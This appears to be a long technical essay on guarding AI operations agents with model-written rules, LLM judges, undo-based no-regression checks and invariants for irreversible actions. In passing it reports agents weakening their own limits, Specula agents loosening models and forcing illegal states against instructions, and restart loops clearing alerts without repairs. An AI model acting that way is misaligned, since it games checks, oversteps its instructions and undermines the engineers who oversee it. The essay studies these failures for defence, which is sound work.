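Even without a good judge, a mined rule can be useful if breaking it triggers a question instead of a refusal. A checkpoint could allow changes that resemble past ones and ask an engineer about any that break a mined rule. In December, the bookshop's engineer would have received a message saying that the agent wanted to start 36 copies at once and that the previous maximum was five. If the agent makes 200 changes a week and 5% break a mined rule, the engineer has ten questions to answer, which is manageable. At 50%, the engineer would have 100 and would soon approve everything without reading it.

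## Rules that language models write or check

Mined rules need a judge who can tell a requirement from a habit. Language models are a candidate, since they read manuals, source code and postmortems much faster than engineers do. Researchers have proposed three different jobs for them:

- A model drafts general rules, people approve them, and an ordinary program enforces them.
- A model writes a policy for one task, and an ordinary program enforces it until the task ends.
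- A model compares each proposed action with a written policy and decides whether to allow it.

With the first two, people and programs can examine the model's work before the agent acts, but the third leaves nothing to examine until the model produces its verdict.

### From a postmortem to a rule

Suppose the bookshop gives a model its postmortem of the December outage, in which 36 new storefront copies overwhelmed the catalogue program. Because the shop had never started more than five copies together, the model might draft this rule:

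> new copies(storefront) − old copies(storefront) ≤ 5

The rule would have stopped the outage, but it is too narrow, because other programs may load the catalogue too. Asked for something more general, the model might apply the same limit to every program, which is too broad. A better rule limits what caused the damage:

> copies loading the catalogue + copies about to start loading it ≤ 12

| Event | Storefront limit of 5 | Limit of 5 for every program | Limit of 12 loading at once |
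|---|---|---|---|
| The agent adds 36 storefront copies | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| The search program, which also loads the catalogue, adds 20 copies | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| The agent restarts 40 storefront copies together | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| The agent adds five storefront copies seven times, a second apart | Allowed | Allowed | Refused from the third request |
| The checkout, which does not load the catalogue, adds ten copies | Allowed | Refused wrongly | Allowed |

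All three drafts pass a replay of the December outage, so the shop cannot use the replay to choose between them. The third also needs information that the postmortem lacks. Somebody has to measure how many copies the catalogue can supply, and the checkpoint needs a current count of the copies that are loading.

### How well models draft rules

*AgentSpec* (2025) tested both kinds of mistake. It presents a small language for rules with a trigger, a condition and a response, as in "before the robot pours, if the target must stay dry, stop". The researchers first wrote rules by hand, then asked OpenAI's o1 to write them. For two of the three agents, o1 also saw a tenth of the risky cases as examples.

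On the remaining cases, o1's rules stopped 87.26% of the risky programs that a coding agent tried to run. For a self-driving system, where o1 had no example cases, its rules prevented five of eight traffic violations. The result for a household robot is ambiguous because *AgentSpec* reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, but describes the precision as the share of risky cases stopped, which is the usual definition of recall. The rules therefore missed either about 4% or about 29% of the dangerous actions.

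Some of o1's rules were too narrow. One meant to protect critical configuration files covered only those named in the examples, and a speed limit for fog and rain applied only to the fast lane. Others were too broad. One banned all pouring, which stopped the robot from watering a houseplant. The researchers' own rules for the robot stopped every hazardous task and lowered its success on safe tasks only from 58.62% to 54.26%, but they wrote those rules from detailed descriptions of the risks.

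o1 is the only model in that experiment, and it is now old. Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reparo*, ran a larger test with newer models on access rules, which determine who may do what. They collected 228 software projects that use the policy languages Cedar, OpenFGA or Rego, the last of which is also common in Kubernetes checks. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote rules from each project's code, comments and documentation, without seeing the developers' own rules. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 read the same material and wrote test requests with the expected answers.

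After the models repaired the errors that official validators reported, 99% to 100% of the rules were valid, meaning only that they were well-formed. The rules' decisions matched the expected answers in 98% to nearly 100% of tests for OpenFGA, 82% to 87% for Cedar and 76% to 80% for Rego. Most OpenFGA decisions depended on at most one condition, while more than a third of Cedar and Rego decisions depended on six or more. Two people reviewed 390 of the tests and found 8.5% of the Rego ones faulty, so faulty tests probably explain less than half of Rego's mismatches.

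Rules can also score highly while leaving out a lot. For one monitoring platform, Claude Sonnet 5's rules covered only one module, yet they passed all 34 of GPT-5.4's tests. In OpenFGA, the tests could refer only to things already named in the rules.

Developers also make mistakes in the rules they write. Between 41% and 56% of the projects' own rules failed the validators, although the monitoring platform's rules failed only because a small configuration file was missing.

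Earlier tests on cloud access rules found similar problems. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) used a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, to compare model-written rules with correct ones. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) describes model-written rules as mostly correct but subtly different from what the administrator specified, even when the prompt is very precise.

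*Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) tests whether models can repair faulty Kubernetes files. It counts a file as corrected when it fits the official format and no detection tool reports a problem. A model could therefore get full marks without knowing of any danger that the tools were not written to detect.

### Specula: invariants with evidence

The most ambitious system of this kind is Specula, which Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, applied to 48 open-source programs, including MongoDB. It works in five steps:

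1. AI agents read the program's code, documents, tests, past fixes and reported problems, and write invariants.
2. They write a model of the program in TLA+ that keeps the behaviour the invariants depend on and leaves out the rest.
3. They run the real program, record what it does, and check that the model allows it.
4. A model checker searches the model for a state that violates an invariant.
5. For each violation, an agent tries to make the real program misbehave in the same way.

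Each invariant must cite its origin, such as a line of code, a comment or a past fix. This discourages the agents from inventing rules or copying them from textbooks. For example, a standard textbook rule for databases that copy data between servers is that a committed entry must already be on disk. That rule would have flagged correct behaviour in MongoDB, which can be set to report an entry as committed once most servers hold it in memory, because that is faster. Specula found this decision in MongoDB's revision history and wrote a weaker rule, that a server must have an entry in its own log before reporting it as committed.

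Eighty-seven percent of the invariants cite code or comments, 74% cite issue trackers and similar discussions, and only 20% cite documentation or reference literature. An invariant can have several sources.

A violation may come from a bug in the program, a mistake in the model or a wrong invariant. The agents may revise an invariant only if they have evidence that it was wrong, and they revised invariants in 36 of the 48 systems. One draft invariant for SONiC, a network operating system, required that a link's two gateways never both be on standby. The model checker kept finding legitimate exceptions, such as when one gateway hands over to the other. After four counterexamples, the agents arrived at a rule that Cheng and colleagues judged correct. A checkpoint that enforced the first draft could have blocked the handover that keeps the link working.

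Specula found 249 bugs, of which 207 were new. The researchers reported 89 to the developers, who have so far confirmed 68 and fixed 24. One bug could freeze programs that use libgomp, a library for parallel computing, and had been in the code for at least five years. Another was in SONiC, where a setup step notified every dependent component that a service was available, but the shutdown step did not notify them that it was gone.

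Most of these runs used Claude Opus 4.8. On five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs, while the same model found two without Specula's process and three with only the standard TLA+ tools. Specula found only 10 of the 62 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with Claude Haiku 4.5. The experiments include no model newer than Opus 4.8, but the trend suggests newer ones would do better. A typical check took under four hours and cost $57.

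Almost half of the violations that reached the fifth step turned out to come from mistakes in the model or the invariants. A company writing rules for an operations agent has no final step as convenient, because it cannot overload its live catalogue to find out whether a rule was necessary.

### Checks on a draft

Some tests of a drafted rule need only logic. Let P be the set of states that the existing rules permit, and R the set that the draft permits. A solver can look for two defects:

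> contradiction: P ∩ R = ∅
>
> emptiness: P ⊆ R

Suppose a model reads a postmortem about double charges and drafts the rule "no payment program may have more than one copy". The bookshop already requires at least two copies of the checkout, which is a payment program, so no state satisfies both rules. A draft can also be empty, meaning that it forbids nothing the existing rules allow. "The checkout must have at least one copy" is empty because the bookshop already requires two.

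Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, also use a solver to find gaps. A model drafts rules from descriptions of an agent's tools, and the solver searches for a case that the rules allow but that breaks a fixed safety assertion A:

> P ∖ A ≠ ∅

If the solver finds such a case, the model revises the rules. The rules take effect only when no such case remains and an administrator has approved them. The guarantee is complete only relative to the assertions that somebody wrote beforehand, although Zhang and colleagues write that this process eliminates exploitable loopholes. Some facts that the rules depend on, such as whether an address came from an untrusted email, come from a language model's reading of the text, and the proof does not cover misreadings.

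A solver also does not show whether a rule is running. The 67 empty checks in Wu's system could have passed every logical test, because the fault was in how the checking program loaded them.

Replay tests a draft on records of real events. Past failures can expose missing conditions, and ordinary work can expose rules that refuse too much. Suppose a draft refuses none of the last 1,000 useful changes. If future changes resemble those, the 95% upper bound on its refusal rate is

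> 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

But if only 20 of the recorded changes were repairs during an outage, the bound for repairs is about 14%. Replay therefore gives the least assurance about outage repairs, which are the changes an agent most needs to make.

Some automatic tests will almost always pass. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes a system that reads the conditions in a drafted rule and adds any missing values to the test requests so that the rule allows those requests. Such a test will pass even if the model has added a condition that nobody wanted. *VeriGuard* (2025) has a model write both the policy code and the conditions for the code to meet, then verifies the code against those conditions. If the model misunderstood the request, both may contain the same error.

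People can catch such errors if they can follow what they are approving. In the Reparo study, reviewers needed 30 to 60 seconds to judge one request and its expected answer. This suggests showing an engineer both the code and the decisions that a draft would change, such as "this rule would have refused ten extra checkout copies during the last sale". An engineer might approve "at most five new copies for every program" as a formula, but would probably object to that refusal.

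Rules that refuse too much can also leave a company without their protection. According to *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), developers may switch enforcement off entirely if it interferes with the agent too often.

### A policy for each task

A policy written for one task can be much stricter than general rules, which have to allow everything an agent might ever need. In *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), a model reads the user's request and some trusted background, such as the folder structure, and lists the actions and values the task requires. A program then blocks everything else. Text that the agent reads later, including an attacker's instructions, cannot change the policy.

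This approach would suit cases like PocketOS, because a policy for fixing a credential problem in the staging environment would not allow deleting a production volume. But the approach wouldn't have helped the bookshop in December, because adding storefront copies was the agent's task.

Incidents are also awkward tasks to write a policy for. These systems treat the user's request as trusted, but an incident at night usually starts with an alarm, which may contain text from outside the company. The cause is also unknown at first. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) keeps the policy fixed throughout the task, and warns in its limitations section that an incomplete policy permits harm while an overly strict one blocks useful work. If the alarm points to the checkout but the fault is in the database, a policy written from the alarm will forbid the repair.

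Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026), in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, describe a setting where the request is precise enough to check an action against. An operating system asks an AI-written disk driver to write to blocks 100 to 107, and the driver proposes to write at block 200. A small handwritten program compares the proposed write with the original request and rejects the write. They have not built this design, and their guarantee excludes errors in the specification. The design relies on a request that determines almost every detail of the correct action, whereas a request such as "the checkout is slow" determines almost none.

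*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed policies that a system generates or rewrites while an agent is working, and found them in four research papers but no production systems.

### A model as the judge

A model that judges each action can apply a rule that has no exact condition, such as "do not overload other programs". An engineer would have to choose numbers before enforcing that rule at a Kubernetes checkpoint. The model might also flag an agent's request for 36 new copies at once as unusual, even if no policy mentions copies.

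However, anyone who can influence what a language model judge reads may influence its decision. The judge may also give different verdicts on the same action on different days. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* argues for converting instructions into Cedar rules because an attacker cannot persuade a deterministic program to ignore a rule.

In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues write that Google uses both a model and a separate control program, Actus, to check its operations agents. The model grades the agents' past investigations. Before an action reaches the live system, Actus runs a trial of it, checks that it relates to an open incident and looks for conflicting actions. If the risk looks high, Actus sends the request to an engineer.

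Adding more judges is an obvious way to make verdicts more reliable, but it helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared the errors of ten model judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs. If n judges all have the same correlation ρ, they provide about as much information as

> n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For ten judges this is 10 ÷ 2.89, or about 3.5, which agrees with the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones, because the formula approaches 1 ÷ 0.21.

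### Shared blind spots

The main objection to having one model write rules and another check them is that their errors are correlated. Both were probably trained on thousands of pages that recommend adding copies when traffic rises. The first may therefore write no rule against doing so, and the second may not flag the omission.

Suppose each model misses 20% of hazards. If their misses were independent, both would miss 4%. With a correlation of 0.21, the share is

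> 0.2² + 0.21 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 7.4%

The second model is still well worth having, though the remaining risk is nearly twice what it would be if the two models erred independently. These figures use a correlation measured on judging tasks. The correlation for hazards that no document mentions is unknown, and it may be much higher because neither model would have anything to read about them.

Models' errors may also be becoming more correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities improve.

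People also share blind spots. In a 1986 experiment, Leveson and John Knight had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-warning program, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using models from several companies and three programming languages. They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

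Ron and colleagues then took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. But the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, and the worst had 419. Voting removed errors that only one program in a group made, including those of a program that failed 10,469 times when run alone, but it removed almost none of the errors that programs shared.

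### Separating the author from the checker

Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that Google's approach requires strict isolation between the agent that generates code and the agent that defines the tests or reviews the result. Engineers approve the detailed specification before either agent starts. The account gives no measurement of how much this helps.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write tests for faulty programs. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when the model had written the program earlier in the same conversation, and 25% when it started a new conversation and saw only the task description. Showing a model both the description and the code was hardly better than showing it the code alone, which suggests that the models mostly wrote tests that matched what the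 code did.

This kind of separation requires only a new conversation. For an operations agent, the model that writes the rules should see the documents and past outages but not the agent's plan. But even the independent tests missed three quarters of the faults, though Konstantinou and colleagues had chosen faults that were hard to detect.

Using models from different companies should help further, since models from one developer share more errors. The Reparo study did so but still warns that errors may be correlated, because the model that writes the rules and the model that checks them read the same documents. If the bookshop's documents never mention that each storefront copy loads the whole catalogue, neither model will learn it from them. An engineer who remembers the previous sale might know it, so human approval adds most when the reviewer knows things that nobody wrote down.

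### An agent that drafts its own limits

An agent that helps write its own rules might also make them convenient for itself. This need not involve long-term scheming, because when a rule blocks a task, weakening the rule is often the easiest way to finish.

Similarly, when a model of a program failed to match the program's recorded behaviour, Specula's agents tended to loosen the model until it allowed almost anything. Specula counters this by checking the loosened model against the invariants. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached the final step, and in six cases the agent violated its instructions by forcing an illegal state into the running program to make the bug appear. Cheng and colleagues saw no such violation with Claude Opus 4.8.

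In the bookshop, an agent that meets the limit of 12 might propose raising it to 40 because a sale is on. The proposal would sound reasonable, and a tired engineer might approve it. A solver can at least detect what kind of change this is. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier system, Progent, that determines whether an update narrows or widens what an agent may do. A company could require human approval for any update that permits something new:

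> new P ⊄ old P

Updates that only tighten the rules carry less of this risk, but they still need some review because an agent could tighten a rule until it blocks the next repair.

### Known hazards and new ones

Most work on model-written rules starts from a hazard someone has already described. o1 had risk descriptions or traffic laws, the models in the Reparo study had the projects' code and documents, and the bookshop's model had a postmortem. Without having to discover a hazard, a model that drafts rules better can turn such material into working checks and may also fix some faulty ones, for example by changing a test of single devices into a test of the whole request. The new checks would reduce the number of uncoded expectations.

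Specula comes closest to discovering new rules. It found 207 new bugs, and some of the expectations they violated had probably never been written down. In the SONiC case, the rule was that a shutdown must notify every component that the setup had notified. A careful reader could infer this from the setup code without finding it stated anywhere.

A model might infer operational limits in the same way. From files showing that the database allows 300 connections and that each storefront copy opens ten, it could propose a maximum of 30 copies without waiting for an outage, if nothing else uses the database. It could not propose the limit of 12 on catalogue loading, because that number depends on how the catalogue program behaves under load and is not in any file.

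Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Specula's invariants may not capture every property a system should have, and their bug counts leave out failures for which the agents wrote no invariant. To estimate what share of failures such rules would miss for an operations agent, a company could give a model its files as they stood a year ago and score the resulting rules on the outages and useful repairs since then. None of the studies above ran this test.

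## Specifications that judge outcomes instead of listing forbidden states

A team can also judge an operations agent by what its changes do to the service. The agent must leave the system no worse than it found it, and it must be able to undo any change that makes things worse. The team then doesn't have to foresee that 36 new storefront copies would overwhelm a catalogue program, as long as it can measure the damage in time to reverse it.

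### Harm without a forbidden action

*SRE-Marathon*, the benchmark in which agents repaired almost nothing, used both kinds of specification. It forbade three operations: reading secrets, deleting the application's whole section of the cluster, and editing the benchmark's own rules. No agent attempted any of them. The benchmark also measured the harm to users:

> D = ∫ min(1, e(t) + ℓ(t)) · q(t) dt

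Here e is the share of requests that fail at time t, ℓ is the share that take longer than 2.5 seconds, and q is the number of requests per second, so D is roughly the number of requests that failed or were slow. The researchers also ran the same schedule of faults with no agent and divided the agent's D by that run's D. A result above 100% means users would have been better off without the agent.

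Seven of the 19 combinations of method and model scored above 100%. The worst, at 150.5%, collected data from the system and asked Kimi K2.5 for one repair plan in each round. The smaller differences may be noise, because a method that seems to have made no changes scored 92.8% with one model and 98.6% with another. A careful team would also forbid more than three operations. Still, several agents did considerable harm while obeying every prohibition, and only the outcome measure detected that harm.

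Operators of a live service cannot observe what would have happened without the agent. The obvious substitute is to compare the system before and after each change.

### The no-regression rule in STRATUS

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built an operations agent around this comparison. STRATUS consists of four agents, which detect failures, diagnose them, repair them and undo failed repairs. The first two can only read. The severity of a state s is

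> μ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

A is the set of active alerts, V is the set of broken service agreements (promises to customers, such as a maximum response time), and L is the lost capacity, counted in unhealthy machines. The weights are positive, and a complete crash has infinite severity.

STRATUS treats each repair as a transaction, a group of commands that it either keeps or reverses as a whole:

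1. It records the state of the system.
2. The repair agent executes its commands in order.
3. STRATUS measures severity again. If the system is running and severity is no higher than before, the change stays, or "commits". Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent replaces the packaged file that a program runs from. It stops all copies of the program, installs the new file and starts three copies. Severity goes from 15 to 22 and then to 11, so the change commits. With a bad file, severity goes from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

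The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- Only one agent at a time can change the system.
- Undo restores the recorded state exactly.
- A transaction contains a limited number of commands, which STRATUS sets at 20.

Chen and colleagues prove by induction that severity between transactions never exceeds its level when STRATUS first detects the failure. Reading data leaves the system's state unchanged. A repair that commits ends in a state no more severe than the one it started from, and a repair that fails returns the system to that starting state. Severity therefore never increases from one state to the next. Because this is a safety property, an agent that never repairs anything also satisfies it.

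### What the proof leaves out

The guarantee holds between transactions, but customers also use the shop while a transaction is running. In the example with the bad file, the program had no running copies for a while, and severity doubled before the undo. A hand-written rule requiring at least two running copies would have blocked the first command.

The proof also assumes that only the agents change the system, but on a live service, faults spread and traffic rises and falls. If the morning rush begins during a good repair, severity may be higher at the end, and STRATUS would then undo the repair. It may also commit a harmful change because traffic fell in the meantime. Unlike a before-and-after comparison, the run without an agent in *SRE-Marathon* corrects for these effects.

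A weighted sum also allows trade-offs that the company might not want. If each alert has a weight of 1 and each broken service agreement has a weight of 2, an agent can lower severity by one by clearing three alerts about internal reports while breaking one service agreement with customers.

### Results with older and newer models

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two sets of simulated cloud failures. With GPT-4o, it solved 9 of the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, while the benchmark's own agent solved 6 with the same model. In ITBench, it solved 9 of 18 (50%), compared with 9.2% for that benchmark's agent. But in eight ITBench problems, STRATUS benefited from a quirk of the test that made the injected fault disappear when the failing copies were restarted. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *SREGym*, a later benchmark by an overlapping team, that a simple restart loop can "solve"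 eight of the 18 by clearing the alert without fixing the defect. An agent judged on alerts can therefore succeed without repairing anything.

To measure the contribution of undo, Chen and colleagues ran two reduced versions on the 13 AIOpsLab problems:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds |
| Further attempts without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
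| Further attempts after undo | 9 | 812 seconds |

Retrying helped very little unless STRATUS first undid the failed attempt. But with so few problems, a gap of six between the last two versions would arise about 5% of the time even if undo made no difference.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models need less help. In *AOI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 with AIOpsLab's own agent on the same 13 problems, and it solved ten. They also report that premature repairs by STRATUS corrupted the system's state, which exact undo should have prevented, but they were promoting a competing design. Their design separates reading from writing and holds back changes until it has gathered enough evidence. With GPT-4o-mini, it solved seven of the 13 problems and STRATUS solved three.

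Clark and colleagues ran each agent three times on each of SREGym's 90 problems. They also repeated the test with brief, unrelated disturbances every five minutes, such as a copy of another program restarting.

| Agent, both with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Repaired, no disturbances | Repaired, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 75.6% | 76.3% |

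Clark and colleagues credit undo and retry for STRATUS's high score without disturbances, but they do not isolate the reason it scored lower with disturbances. An unrelated failure may sometimes have raised severity just after a good repair, causing STRATUS to reverse it. All the agents also tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they found, which was sometimes a disturbance.

When run without disturbances, STRATUS repaired 62% of the faults it had diagnosed wrongly. An advantage of judging outcomes is that a team can accept a repair without knowing what caused the fault. However, success rates don't measure how well a no-regression rule limits the damage from failed repairs, which is the rule's main purpose.

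### The stopped backup

Suppose the bookshop adopts the severity formula, with a weight of 1 for an alert, 5 for a broken service agreement and 3 for an unhealthy machine. At 2:20 one morning, the nightly backup reads the order database so heavily that the checkout slows down. The agent stops the backup and turns off its schedule. The checkout recovers, leaving one minor alert:

> before: 4×1 + 1×5 + 1×3 = 12
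>
> after: 1×1 + 0×5 + 0×3 = 1

The change commits, and by this measure it is an excellent repair, but the shop no longer has a nightly backup. If the database's disk fails 11 days later, the shop loses every order since the last complete backup, almost 12 days' worth. The agent could have undone its change at any time by turning the schedule back on, but nothing prompted it to because severity never rose.

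The engineers could add a term for h, the number of hours since the last complete backup:

> w₄ · max(0, h − 24)

This would still not stop the change. If the previous backup finished at 3:00 the morning before, h is about 23.3 when the agent stops the job, so the new term is zero. It becomes positive 40 minutes later, after the change has committed. To catch this, the engineers would have to think of backups in advance, and then either keep measuring after each commit or measure whether the next backup will finish on time.

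The severity formula is therefore itself a hand-written specification. During an incident, it defines a permitted set of states, just as a list of invariants does:

> P = {s : μ(s) ≤ b}

Any hazard that does not show up in alerts, agreements or capacity can lie inside P. The formula is usually broader than an invariant, though, because a single alert for slow checkouts covers hundreds of causes that nobody has listed. The bookshop's four outages show where each approach works:

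| Outage | Shop's three rules, with working checks | No-regression rule |
|---|---|---|
| March: one copy of the checkout | Refused | Allowed, because severity rises only when the machine fails, hours later |
| June: database open to the internet | Refused | Allowed, because opening the port raises no alert |
| September: cache restarted in the evening | Allowed | Detected, but undo cannot refill the cache |
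| December: 36 new storefront copies | Allowed | Detected, and undo removes the copies |

The invariants block risky changes before anything has gone wrong. The no-regression rule limits harm that nobody foresaw, but only after it has begun to affect customers. Even in December, undoing the change might have come too late. SREGym includes overloads that continue after their cause is gone because programs keep retrying failed requests. If the storefront behaved this way, removing the 36 copies would not restore the catalogue.

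### Google's control plane for agents

Google combines fixed rules with judgements about current conditions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a design in which an agent called AI Operator investigates alarms and chooses repairs. A control program called Actus screens the repairs for conflicts and other risks before carrying them out.

Google requires every tool that agents use to support a dry run, which predicts the effects of a change without making it. It also assesses the risk of each action from live conditions, including deployments in progress, other incidents, the time of day and how much more the service can fail before it misses its reliability target. For example, moving traffic away from a group of servers may be safe at night but dangerous during a regional peak.

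AI Operator can repair minor incidents alone but needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. If Actus detects a raised risk or an abnormal state, it sends the request to a human for approval, even if the agent had permission to act alone. After a repair, AI Operator waits for the alarm to clear and investigates again if it doesn't. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that can pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or withdraw the agents' permission to act alone across the company.

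Some of these parts could catch a hazard that no rule names. A dry run could reveal an unexpected effect, but only if the simulation includes it. For the bookshop's December change, it would predict 40 running copies, but it would predict the catalogue's collapse only if somebody had modelled what each copy loads at start-up. A dry run can also repeat the mistake of the check it supports, as one would have in Azure's West US region if it had examined each device separately.

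The return to human approval is probably more useful against unknown hazards. An unusual state can trigger it even if nobody has worked out what might go wrong, and the engineer may know something that nobody has written down. The Red Button can limit the damage from any hazard, but somebody has to notice the damage first. The check for conflicting actions is closer to an ordinary invariant.

Google publishes figures on speed, but none on how many hazards these safeguards caught or missed, or how many good repairs they delayed. Suggested explanations for incidents shortened the average time to mitigate them by 10%, and automatically assembled dashboards shortened it by about 44% for the incidents they support. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also report that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, which shows that the design is practical but doesn't show how safe it is.

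### Several agents changing one system

STRATUS allows one agent at a time to make changes, but a large company has many agents and engineers working at once, which makes undo risky. Suppose an agent saves a copy of a program's deployment record at 10:00 and then changes the record. An engineer corrects a memory limit in the same record at 10:05, and the agent undoes its change at 10:10. If the agent restores the whole copy, it also restores the wrong limit.

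CloudWeaver, a layer that Li and colleagues propose for coordinating conflicting agents, could prevent this by making the engineer's change wait. It keeps a map of the company's cloud resources and what each depends on. Before it forwards a request, it locks the resource the request would change and places a weaker lock on whatever contains that resource. Two agents can then create machines in the same network at once, but neither can delete the network until the other has finished.

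CloudWeaver also reserves limited capacity. If a network has ten free addresses and two agents each need six, the second agent has to wait or change its plan. It receives an explanation that includes what the first agent is trying to do, so it has no reason to keep retrying blindly.

Li and colleagues tried CloudWeaver on six Azure requests from three sessions. Sending them one at a time took 33.03 seconds. Sending each as soon as it was ready took 18.33 seconds, but Azure rejected one because it was still processing another change to the same network. With CloudWeaver, all six succeeded in 25.55 seconds. The trial was very small and tested conflicts that Azure itself would reject. CloudWeaver also needs a set of rules for each cloud provider. It could enforce the bookshop's limit of 12 copies loading the catalogue only if someone had discovered that limit and entered it.

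### Changes that undo cannot reverse

An action a is reversible if some other action a⁻¹ always restores the earlier state:

> a⁻¹(a(s)) = s

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's memory, which software can always roll back, from the outside world, which software can only partly restore. Kubernetes makes undo look easier than it is because it keeps a record of the desired state. STRATUS stores the earlier versions of each record it changes and restores them in reverse order. Restoring a deleted replica's record starts a new replica but does not recover the requests the old one was handling. Likewise, closing a database's port does not retrieve data that strangers have already copied.

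STRATUS refuses destructive actions unless it can make them reversible. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. A similar rule would have saved PocketOS's database. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that exact undo remains difficult for an application's own data and for interactions with outside systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, reports that rollback is the rarest capability and that even fewer systems can reverse outside effects such as payments and deletions. *POLAR* (2026) objects that STRATUS builds its undo steps from the actions it has just taken, so engineers can inspect those steps only after it has acted.

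Undoing and retrying can also repeat an action. Suppose an agent orders a replacement server, and a later step fails. Restoring the agent's earlier memory removes the record of the order, so the agent orders again in slightly different words, and the supplier sends two servers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) counts a retry as safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt never happened, that repeating it has no further effect, or that the receiver discards duplicates. Some newer systems hold outgoing requests in an outbox until they have checked the whole plan. This works for emails and orders, but a repair often has to take effect before anyone can tell whether it helped.

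Rolling a program back to an earlier version is also becoming riskier. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that when AI writes code quickly, dozens of other changes may have followed the faulty one, and a rollback removes them all, including security fixes. They recommend switching off only the faulty feature or deploying a targeted patch.

### Seven invariants for irreversible actions

Yin (2026), in *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions*, studied agents that move cryptocurrency, where undo is not available at all. These agents do not run cloud services, but an operations agent faces the same problem whenever it deletes data permanently. Yin's system first shows the user a preview τ of the exact transfer. It must then satisfy this condition:

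> what happens is either nothing, or τ exactly once

Yin derived seven invariants by working through the ways in which this condition could fail:

1. The system cannot sign a transfer until it has a confirmation of the preview.
2. It checks the current balance on the ledger immediately before signing.
3. If it cannot tell whether a transfer went through, it reports uncertainty instead of failure.
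4. It never reports success without finding the transfer on the ledger.
5. A program acting for the user can make only the kinds of transfer the user has authorised.
6. The agent cannot retry until the ledger shows that the first attempt did not happen.
7. The system recognises duplicate deliveries of the same request.

The sixth invariant came from a real loss. An agent received a false report that its swap of 200 USDT, a digital currency tied to the dollar, had failed, so it tried again and exchanged 400 in total. The check for the first invariant was also once faulty. Some programs sent the answer "false" as text, which Python treats as true, so the system accepted unconfirmed transfers as confirmed.

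Yin proves that the seven invariants guarantee the condition for a defined set of faults. Such a proof is a better basis than a list of remembered accidents, but it does not cover whether the preview matches what the user wanted. An unattended agent that misreads "send one unit" as ten can preview ten, pass every check and send ten. Similarly, an operations agent could carry out a repair correctly but on the wrong program.

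Yin tested the invariants on 60 prompts designed to provoke mistakes:

| Model | Passed without the invariants | Passed with them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10.2% | 81.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 10.0% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 60.0% |

The gain averages about 74 percentage points on the first two models but only about three on Gemini, which declined to make a transfer on 46 of the 60 prompts even when it had no invariants. The large gains probably overstate the benefit in real use. In the runs without invariants, Yin recorded only each model's first move and did not let it see a result and reconsider. Refusing also counted as a pass whenever the transfer should not have gone ahead.

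Even so, the same rules can look indispensable with one agent and nearly useless with another, because agents attempt different dangerous actions. A company that replaces its agent's model should therefore measure coverage again.

### Delay and refused repairs

In Yin's working system, which has a cautious design, 28 of 87 automatic runs of a recurring purchase succeeded. Another 28 passed the decision to a person, 21 ended in an error and 10 stopped for safety. These counts do not show how many of the 59 unfinished runs would have been safe to complete.

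The main drawback of STRATUS is that it is slow. With GPT-4o, it averaged 812 seconds per AIOpsLab problem, compared with 223 for the benchmark's own agent, and cost about four times as much. It retried at least once on more than 80% of the problems. Each attempt also needs an observation period, and its length is hard to choose. Watching every change for ten minutes adds half an hour to an outage if three repairs fail. If the agent watches for only one minute, it misses slow damage and might reverse a good repair, since a restarted program has fewer working copies until it finishes loading. Recovery can also take longer than ten minutes, as it did in Azure's Sweden Central region, which took 18 minutes to recover after engineers had made the right change.

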